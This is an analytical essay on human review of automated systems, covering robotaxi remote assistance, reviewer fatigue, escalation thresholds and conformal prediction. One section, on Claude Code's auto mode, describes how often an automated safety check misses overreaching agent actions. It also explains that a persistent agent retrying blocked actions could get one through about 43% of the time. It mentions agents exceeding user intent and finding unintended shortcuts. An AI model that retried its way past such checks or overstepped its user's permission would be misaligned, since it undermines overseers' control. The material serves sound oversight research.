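People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The volunteers judged each image separately, so their task resembles answering requests more than Mackworth's did. But a robotaxi sends a request because its software has found something difficult, whereas these images had not been flagged as suspicious.

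Over-reliance on a machine's suggestion, or automation bias, also affects people who judge one case at a time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82% and 46%.

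These results are most relevant to companies whose cars propose a plan for an agent to approve, as Motional's and May Mobility's do. A question such as "Which lane do the cones close?" does not suggest an answer, so the agent has to look at the scene to answer it.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, analyzed 210 hours of video from a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The nurses answered alarms while doing other work, which is closer to remote assistance than watching a dial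 is. The study was observational, so nurses may also have been slower because periods with many alarms are busy in other ways.

### What mostly false alarms teach a reviewer

A detector can be very good and still produce almost nothing but false alarms, if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one event in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 95% of the dangerous events and 5% of the safe ones. Then

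share of alerts that are real = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9%

Out of 100,000 events, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 safe events. The reviewers therefore receive 5,090 alerts, about 53 false ones for every real one. At 30 seconds per alert, they spend about 27 minutes reviewing for each dangerous event they could catch.

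Improving detection to 100% would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 2.0%. Reducing false alarms would have a much larger effect. If the detector flagged 0.5% of safe events instead of 5%, 16% of alerts would be real, and if it flagged 0.1%, almost half would be.

A reviewer in the original example soon learns that the answer is nearly always "safe". Because this expectation is correct, it is hard to remove through training, but it makes the rare dangerous event easier to miss. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of the tools when one image in 100 contained one. If reviewers missed the same share of the 95 dangerous events that the detector found, they would catch about 67 of the 100 that occurred.

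An overall accuracy score would not reveal the problem. A reviewer who marks every alert "safe" without looking is right 98.1% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly marks 3% of the safe events as dangerous is right 96.9% of the time, so a company that ranked its staff by accuracy would rank the careful reviewer lower. The company needs separate error rates for dangerous and safe events. McNamara writes that Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, but does not say whether it separates the two kinds of error.

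### The Austin school bus

The agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin in January 2026 had been asked a direct question about a stationary scene, in daylight and clear weather. According to NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a street with no central divider, and the Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question, and another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road before the agent replied. The Waymo car then drove on and a car behind it followed, so six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus.

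NTSB has established that the answer was wrong and that the car set off after receiving it, but it has not determined the probable cause. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates its findings.

Several explanations fit the known facts. The agent may have seen four cars drive past the bus and concluded that its signals were off. The video may have shown the lights and stop arms poorly. The agent may have answered out of habit, if most questions of this kind concern buses with inactive signals. Or the agent may have pressed the wrong button. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to know what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it and how the agent had answered similar questions before.

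Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's license and why the car followed unsafe advice. The lack of a US license seems an unlikely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and the office's complaint about foreign licenses concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The second question is more useful. The car had already stopped, which was safe, and it would have stayed safe if nobody had answered, so in this case the review made the outcome worse.

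The January incident also differs from the earlier ones that led to Waymo's recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. Waymo traced this fault to a software release of August 2025, linked 12 citations to it, and finished installing a correction on 17 November. The report attributes these cases to the software's reasoning and doesn't mention remote advice. Correcting that reasoning would not stop a car from acting on wrong remote advice, as one did in January.

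It is disputed whether the correction worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the correction. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA's query is not a finding. It is also unclear how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer, so they cannot yet show whether wrong advice is common.

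Even a low error rate could matter at Waymo's scale. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, says its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If 2,000 encounters a week each led to a question and agents answered 99.9% correctly, they would still give two wrong answers a week.

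### Approving what software agents want to do

The best recent measurements of how people answer a long series of requests come from the use of software agents. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

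Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Approving 97% would be right if 97% of the commands were safe, so the high rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. But they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

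To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

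Testers in this experiment made short decisions, each prompted by a request, rather than watching a screen for hours for something to happen. Performance was still much worse in long sessions. Part of the difference may exist because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often other reviewers catch a danger. Anthropic published it while promoting auto mode, a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, and a bad approval would have had no consequences for them. A programmer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully, and Waymo's agents are trained and can lose their certification for a mistake. But the planted commands were obvious, and real dangers can be much subtler.

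According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. A company that adds requests to make an agent safer may therefore get less review if users respond by turning them off. Remote vehicle agents generally can't turn requests off, but they can still answer without looking.

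Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

### When the amount of code doubles

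A reviewer's workload can also double without anyone hiring more reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of completed code changes per engineer. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the shared code.

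Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of changes submitted per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

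| Share of all changes | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The number that received a written comment grew by about two-thirds, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

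This suggests that the reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and that they mostly approved the additional work quickly. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need no comment. But there is no sign that the changes needed less scrutiny than before, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of changes that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. Developers were also not especially likely to submit bug fixes soon after their AI-written changes. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the results do make widespread, obvious breakage unlikely.

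A steady revert rate is much weaker evidence that the reviewers were still doing their job well. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 serious defects, and reviewers used to catch 10 of them but now catch 5. Escaped defects rise from 10 to 15. If one in 10 of those leads to a revert during the study, the reverts they cause rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 changes. That increase would be hard to notice if the company also reverted 20 changes per 1,000 for other reasons.

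Revert rates could also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or because human review had never caught many of the defects that lead to reverts. He and colleagues warn that revert rates miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies might see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

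Researchers could test the reviewers directly by planting known defects in some of the changes and counting how many the reviewers caught, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. They could then compare lightly and heavily loaded reviewers, which is impossible with company-wide revert rates.

### What can reduce reviewers' errors

Good evidence supports breaks for people who watch continuously. Mackworth found that performance did not decline when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. We have less reason to expect such a clear benefit for people who answer requests, but tiredness affects them too. Interiano writes that Aurora's specialists must leave their workstations during breaks, although their shifts last 12 hours. Waymo lists nine-hour shifts. Its agents can log out whenever they feel tired without leaving a car waiting, because the system reassigns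 their work. May Mobility asks its agents before each shift whether they are well rested, but this works only if they can say no without losing pay or favor.

Waymo also keeps interactions short to limit fatigue. This avoids the long watches in Mackworth's experiment. But the permission requests in Anthropic's experiment were also short, and testers still did worse after many of them. Limiting the number of similar questions in a row might help more than shortening each one. A company could test this by comparing agents' error rates on the first and fiftieth question of the same type.

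Seeded test cases help make up for the rarity of real dangers. Airport security systems, for example, insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tested the underlying idea in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* and found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to say that a target is present, not because they become worse at seeing it. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of trials with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare again and there was no feedback.

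In the base-rate example, about 19 of the 1,000 alerts are real. Adding 50 realistic fake dangers would raise the share of alerts that require action from 1.9% to 6.6% and add only 5% to the work. A robotaxi company could replay a recorded scene, as Waymo does in training, but present it as live and discard the agent's answer. Zoox says it regularly tests its agents but doesn't say how. The test cases have to look like real requests, because agents who can recognize them will be careful only during tests. The company should also suspend the tests during a surge, when a fake request would delay a real one.

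A second opinion helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of dangerous events, both miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when they miss the same events.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much people's mistakes overlap with software's, because its automated check judged the same commands as the testers. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 15% of those 937 but only 6 of the 116 the check allowed, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the software alone. The commands the software missed were apparently also harder for people to recognize, so treating their mistakes as independent would have exaggerated the benefit of using both.

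The second reviewer should answer without seeing the first answer, because someone who sees it may simply accept it, as many of the radiologists did with the AI's suggestions. To limit the extra work, a company could ask for a second review only when the first answer would be dangerous if wrong. Wrongly telling a car that a school bus has active signals causes a short delay, whereas wrongly telling it that the signals are off can lead it past children crossing the road. Waymo could accept one agent's "Yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "No".

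Certification by task requires agents to show the necessary knowledge before they handle live requests. It is a sensible defense against errors of ignorance, such as misunderstanding how a tool works. It protects less against lapses of attention, because agents know during the test that every answer counts. McNamara's letter describes Waymo's certificates in detail but gives no error rates, so the public cannot tell how much they help.

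Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. This gives agents a strong reason to be careful, but also a reason not to report errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora instead says it investigates how an error occurred and changes its tools or procedures where appropriate, and it forbids retaliation against employees who report fatigue or safety concerns. If a badly placed camera view or a confusing question caused the error, other agents would still be just as likely to make it after one agent was retrained.

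## Deciding which events go to a person

Reviewers have limited time and make mistakes, so a system that sends them every doubtful event can do worse than one that sends fewer. To choose well, a company has to compare the expected loss from letting the system act alone with the expected loss from asking someone.

### The escalation rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. His rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining and doesn't account for who answers instead. When a fallible reviewer takes over, the system should escalate if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the penalty for review plus the expected loss from the reviewer's error.

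Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer is wrong, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Acting alone costs pC on average and escalating costs r + qC, so the system should escalate when

p > q + r/C

If q is 1%, C is 1,000 and r is 2, the threshold is 1% + 0.2% = 1.2%. When a car has a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 30 if it acts alone and 12 if it sends the event to a reviewer. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is 5 if it acts alone and still 12 with a reviewer, of which 10 comes from the reviewer's mistakes. Sending more events to people can therefore make results worse even when reviewers have plenty of free time.

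This assumes the reviewer's answer replaces the system's. If the car instead moves only when both agree, asking the reviewer as a precaution can prevent errors below the threshold too, but the car will stand still whenever they disagree.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining, r, varies from case to case. This suits a fleet, because r includes the cost of delay as well as the reviewer's time. If each minute of waiting costs 5, the wait of nearly six minutes at the peak of the earlier surge example raises r from 2 to about 32.

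| Situation | Cost of an error (C) | Cost of review (r) | Reviewer error (q) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 1,000 | 2 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Normal evening, minor error | 100 | 2 | 1% | 3% |
| Surge | 1,000 | 32 | 1% | 4.2% |
| Surge, minor error | 100 | 32 | 1% | 33% |
| Surge, grave error | 1,000,000 | 32 | 1% | 1.0% |
| Normal evening, tired reviewer | 1,000 | 2 | 5% | 5.2% |

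During a surge, a car should mostly stop sending a person minor questions, such as those about a pickup spot, but should send grave ones, such as those about a school bus, about as readily as before. A car may also have a third option, such as turning around. If the penalty for that is 10, it is better than either guessing or waiting for an answer to many of the minor questions.

Even 32 is too low, because it includes only the wait of the car that sends the request. In the surge example, each request delays those behind it by 1/210 of a minute, and 10,500 requests arrive before the queue clears. One unnecessary request at the start of the surge therefore adds about 50 minutes of waiting in total across the others. No single car can detect this delay, so the company has to calculate it centrally and either raise the cars' thresholds or filter the requests as they arrive.

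*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on. If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure. This weakens the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that Chow's rule is optimal only when the exact probabilities are known, and that they can't be known in practice.

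That helps less when the threshold is as low as 1.2%. From 1,000 similar past events, a company could estimate a 1.2% error rate only to within about 0.7 percentage points, so it could not reliably tell a 1% risk from a 1.5% risk. For a new type of event, it would have no similar past events to estimate from.

### What a threshold buys

Engineers judge a threshold by plotting coverage, the share of events the system handles alone, against the error rate on those events. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. Suppose a system would handle 950 of 1,000 events correctly if it handled them all. If it sends some to a person instead, the number of errors it still makes depends on how well its confidence ranks the events by how likely it is to be right.

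| Events handled alone | Errors with a perfect ranking | Errors with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 45 |
| 950 | 0 | about 48 |
| 980 | 30 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

With a perfect ranking, 50 reviews remove every error the system would have made alone, compared with two or three errors for a random ranking. Real systems fall in between. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between real and perfect performance to five sources. Some events are ambiguous however good the model is, the model may be too limited, its confidence may rank events in the wrong order, there may be too little test data, and conditions may have changed since training.

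They also found that calibration, a popular remedy, does little to close the gap. Calibration adjusts a system's stated confidence to match how often it is right. If software reports 99% confidence but is right 95% of the time, calibration lowers the reported figure to 95%. But the usual methods adjust every score in the same direction, so the same events stay at the top of the list. The escalation rule still needs calibration because p must be a real probability, but calibration can't correct the order of two events if the original scores ranked the wrong one as more doubtful.

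### Learning to defer

The curve does not account for how well the reviewer would judge each event. A person may easily read a handwritten detour sign that the software cannot interpret, but may judge the distance to a dark object on dim video less accurately than the car's sensors do. A system that escalates whenever its confidence is low does not distinguish between these cases.

Learning to defer trains the system on the reviewer's strengths as well as its own. Madras and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a practical training objective that, in theory, leads to the best possible rule. The training data contain the correct answer and the reviewer's answer for each past event. The system learns to predict the correct answer and whether the reviewer will get it right, and it defers when the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be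 right. This is the escalation rule with a separate q for each event and a review cost of zero.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared several ways of training software to decide which cases to pass to people, using small photographs that about 2,700 online workers had labeled. With the paper's proposed method, the software handled about 52% of the images itself, and the software and people together were much more accurate than either alone. With another method, the combined accuracy was about 95%, but all of that accuracy came from the people, so the method saved little or no reviewing. A company that looked only at the combined accuracy could miss this.

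The choice of reviewer can matter even when reviewers are about equally good on average. In one experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), three groups of human labelers had average accuracies of 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2% after the experimenters deliberately added errors. The software learned which group suited which images and received answers that were substantially more accurate than those averages.

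A reviewer's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. For healthy cases, q therefore rose by 11 percentage points, far more than the 0.2 points that the cost of review adds in the worked example. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. On three tasks, it outperformed methods that ignore time.

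The reviewers in those tests were simulated, though, and the system needs feedback on whether recent answers were right. A robotaxi company may get that feedback quickly if a car gets stuck, but it may get it much later, or never, if the car drives through a junction it should not have entered and nothing happens. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats accuracy as a function of how much work the reviewer has done and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. This method doesn't need immediate feedback, but it requires knowing how quickly people tire.

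None of this work yet describes a fleet. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most studies pair one model with one person and fix the assignment rule in advance from past data. Assigning events is considerably harder with a pool of 70 agents with separate certificates and a queue that changes by the minute.

### Asking early, and asking simpler questions

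A car that requests help early may not have to stop. At 30 mph, a request sent 100 meters before a set of cones gives the agent about seven seconds before the car reaches them. Meanwhile, the software keeps working on the problem, and the scene may change. If a parked truck drives off, for example, the car can cancel the request. Waymo and McNamara both report that the vast majority of Waymo's requests end without an agent's help.

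Withdrawn requests still take up agents' time. Suppose a fleet withdraws 80 of every 100 requests after agents have spent five seconds on each, and the other 20 take 20 seconds each to answer. Agents then spend 400 seconds on withdrawn requests and 400 on requests they answer. Holding each request back for a few seconds would save much of the time spent on withdrawn requests, but it would delay every answer that a car needs.

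Early questions also add a less visible risk, because a request counts as resolved once the software no longer needs an answer, even if the software is wrong. If the software is at first uncertain whether a lane is closed and then wrongly classifies it as open, the request disappears and the car drives into the closed lane. McNamara gives no figure for how often the cars resolve requests correctly on their own.

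Multiple-choice questions save time on each request because choosing an option is faster than drawing a path. In the German experiment described earlier, confirming that a bus could continue took roughly 20 seconds less than setting waypoints. The software can also use the answer without interpreting free text. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* quotes Waymo as saying its requests are "often in the form of multiple choice questions".

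The software writes the question before anyone has looked at the scene, so the right answer may not be among the options. If a police officer is waving traffic onto the sidewalk, "Which lane is open?" has no correct answer, and an agent in a hurry may pick the closest option. Adding "none of these" or "I can't tell" reduces this risk if choosing it keeps the car where it is and sends the request to someone with better tools. But agents will avoid that option if the company judges them mainly on speed.

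Reviewers' answers can also reduce future requests. Motional writes that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data for its software, which should then need less help. But training on a reviewer's mistake can spread it to the whole fleet, so answers that engineers use for training need more checking than answers that only one car uses.

### Choosing who answers, and in what order

A priority queue gets urgent requests answered sooner without adding staff. In the surge example, 250 requests arrive each minute and the reviewers can handle 210. If a fifth of the requests are urgent and go first, they use 50 of the 210 reviews available each minute and hardly wait, even at the peak. The backlog after half an hour is still 1,200 requests, but all of them are less urgent. A less urgent request that arrives just as the surge ends waits about 6.7 minutes instead of 5.7.

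That trade-off is worthwhile if the ranking is right. However, the car usually determines how urgent its own request is. A car that has not detected the ambulance behind it will send an ordinary request and wait longer than it would have in a single queue. Dispatchers and passengers need a way to move a car's request forward. The ranking should also account for waiting time, because a harmless stop can become an obstruction after five minutes. Tesla told Markey that its staff watch a queue of help requests, but did not explain how it orders them.

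Matching requests to certified agents reduces errors but not the workload. Waymo's software gives each agent access only to the tools they are certified to use, and agents cannot change their own access. Matching also affects waiting times (see the earlier section on staffing) and adds a new source of error, because the car has to classify an event before anyone has seen it. If the software misclassifies a flooded street as a stalled vehicle, the request goes to an agent certified for stalled vehicles, who has to notice the error and pass the request on.

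The same escalation rule applies between an ordinary agent and a senior one. Suppose the ordinary agent has a 5% chance of being wrong about a strange scene, the senior agent has a 1% chance, and involving the senior agent costs 20. If an error costs 1,000, the threshold is a 3% chance of error, so the ordinary agent should pass the request on. If an error costs 100, the threshold is 21%, so the ordinary agent should answer. Agents therefore need guidance on the cost of errors as well as on when to feel unsure.

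Waymo's Event Response Team keeps the company's most senior agents free for serious events, but it is small. In February 2026, 70 remote agents were on duty at a typical moment. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the United States, including the whole team, so probably fewer than 35 of those on duty belonged to it. Several serious events at once could occupy much of the team. Every transfer also takes time, because the second person has to understand the scene from the beginning. An alert that goes straight to the team, as a collision alert can, avoids the transfer.

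Escalating an event to someone more senior does not help when the problem requires a person at the scene. Axios reports that after a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way. A remote team that cannot move the car quickly can at best help the officer move it.

### Letting software screen first

Automated screening can remove far more work than any of these designs, because a person sees only the events the software cannot decide. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent. In this mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project, where the user can inspect and undo the changes later. Other actions, such as running most commands or contacting a website, go through a two-stage automated check.

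The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second stage takes longer and examines only what the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

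The second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. That share is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic did not find a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but it reduced one source of error by hiding the agent's explanations from the check, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the result.

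When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. The program asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, it stops instead. Delaying the question saves the user time, because most false alarms lead to just one retry, but it also gives a persistent agent several attempts. If each dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three would get at least one past the check about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³) before anyone heard about it.

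Anthropic has since strengthened the check against artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with a separate set that Apollo kept back. On the separate set alone, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

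Whether a company benefits from adding a screen depends on what its reviewers would catch without one. If careful reviewers would catch 95% of dangerous actions, a screen that passes only 83% of those actions on to them makes detection worse, even if they catch every one they see. If reviewers approve nearly everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the same screen is a large improvement.

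### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Every method described so far depends on the system becoming less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This is the weakest premise in the argument for human review on request, because it tends to fail in new conditions, where review is most valuable.

A classifier usually divides its confidence among the answers it was built to give. Software that can label a road only "clear" or "blocked" must split 100% between those two labels. If its sensor data for standing water closely resembles its data for dark asphalt, it may label a flooded street "clear" with 99.5% confidence. Its estimate of p, the chance of error, is then 0.5%. This is below the escalation rule's threshold of 1.2%, so it sends no request. If the true chance of error is 20%, acting alone has an expected cost of 200, compared with 12 for asking.

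*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that covers the same research as Rabanser and Papernot's paper, measured this effect using photographs with five levels of artificial damage and cancer images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the images became less like the training data, the systems fell further below the perfect curve, a result the thesis describes as "over-confidently wrong". This happened because the cases that remained after the low-confidence ones were set aside were no longer the easy ones.

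Streets differ from photographs and tissue samples, and a car combines data from several sensors over several seconds, which should help. But in 2026 Waymo's software failed to recognize freeway closures in cities where the company had long experience, and this looks like the same kind of failure.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the system's confidence being accurate. It works as follows:

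1. Take 999 past events whose correct answers are known.
2. For each, calculate a score for how poorly the system's prediction fitted the correct answer, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to that answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new event, list every answer whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

If the new event comes from the same mix as the other 999, the list will include the correct answer at least 99% of the time. This is because the event's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 99% chance of being in the first 990. Poor confidence scores make the lists longer, but the guarantee still holds. A car could act when the list contains one answer and send a request when it contains several or none.

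Even in unchanged conditions, the guarantee holds only on average over all events. The lists could include the correct answer 99.5% of the time for common types of event and only 50% of the time for a rare type that makes up 1% of events. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the events the car handles alone. If half the lists contain a single answer, and the car acts alone on those, all of the errors could be among them. The error rate when the car acts alone would then be 2% rather than 1%.

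If the environment changes, the guarantee no longer holds at all, because the new event doesn't come from the same mix and its score is no longer equally likely to fall in each place. Older methods that choose a confidence threshold to guarantee a limit on errors have the same problem, such as one that *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits to Geifman and El-Yaniv.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) used requests to a virtual assistant to measure how much protection such a certificate loses. When the share of requests that the assistant was not built to handle rose to 30%, the precision of the answers it let through fell to 75.3%. Knowing exactly how the mix had changed restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. If the share of events that a fleet handled alone fell from 90% to 45.5%, its reviewers would receive more than five times as many events. A company that keeps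 its safety promise in a new city may therefore need many more reviewers there, at least at first.

Recovering is harder when the events look the same but the correct answers have changed. For example, the same arrangement of cones can close the left lane in one city and the right lane in another. In one test of such a change, the system needed newly labeled examples to restore precision to 91.3%, and its coverage roughly halved. With a change twice as large, recalibration made it decline every request. Monitoring caught only 11.3% of a smaller change within 2,000 checks.

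### Triggers that don't rely on confidence

A company can also send events to people for reasons unrelated to the software's confidence. Waymo's collision alerts work this way, and Tesla's staff respond when a rider asks for help. A company could also alert staff when a car has stood still for 30 seconds, when a city reports a road closure, or when the scene is unlike anything in the training data. *ShiftGuard* evaluates a signal for the last case, which measures how far an image lies from familiar ones.

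Some triggers depend on the planned action instead. May Mobility's agents must approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behavior, so a car would need approval to cross a solid line even when its software has misplaced confidence that crossing is allowed. Anthropic's check always blocks certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, and the user has to leave auto mode to run them.

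Like a second reviewer, a second trigger helps most when it fails on different events from the first. Suppose 1,000 events need review and the software flags 800. If an independent trigger catches half of the other 200, 100 remain unflagged. If the trigger relies on the same cameras as the software and catches only a tenth of the 200, 180 remain unflagged. Every extra trigger also adds false alarms, which affect reviewers as described in the previous section.

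Each trigger also misses some events. A timer catches cars that are stuck but not cars that drive into a closed ramp without stopping. A rule that flags unusual maneuvers misses a car that fails to detect the closure too, because the car plans nothing unusual. A passenger may see the signs and the police lights, as one did in a Waymo car in 2026, but the company's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

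## Reviewing a sample of what was not escalated

Every way of choosing events for review misses some, and a company can't learn how many by studying the events it chose. Suppose two fleets each escalate 2,000 events that needed review, but one misses 100 others and the other misses 4,000. Their request logs could be identical. Passenger complaints, crashes and police citations reveal some missed events, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. To estimate the total, reviewers have to examine a random sample of the episodes that nobody flagged, where an episode is a short stretch of operation, such as 30 seconds of driving or one session with a software agent. Each of these episodes, however ordinary it looks, must have a known chance of selection.

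### Estimating a rate and finding new problems

A company needs a random sample to estimate how often its system misses events. If it wants to discover kinds of failure it doesn't yet know about, reviewers can usually find them faster by looking where they expect trouble.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests several such places in the records of AI agents, including runs that hit an error or a length limit, results that barely passed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut. A robotaxi company could look at hard braking or at trips past reported road closures. If reviewers find 10 failures in 200 records chosen this way, they learn a lot about what goes wrong, but they can't conclude that 5% of all records contain a failure.

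Random sampling is a slow way to discover problems. If reviewers examine one episode in 1,000, a recurring fault will happen 1,000 times on average before they first see it, even if they always recognize it.

A random sample also consists mostly of whatever is common. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) needed 100 recorded sessions with coding agents from a pool of 716. A random draw would have taken about 30 from a single software project, so the researchers drew from the projects in turn. A robotaxi company that has just entered Denver has the same problem. If 1% of its episodes happen there, a random sample of 30,000 contains only about 300 from Denver, not enough to show that the cars there miss few events.

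### How many clean cases are enough

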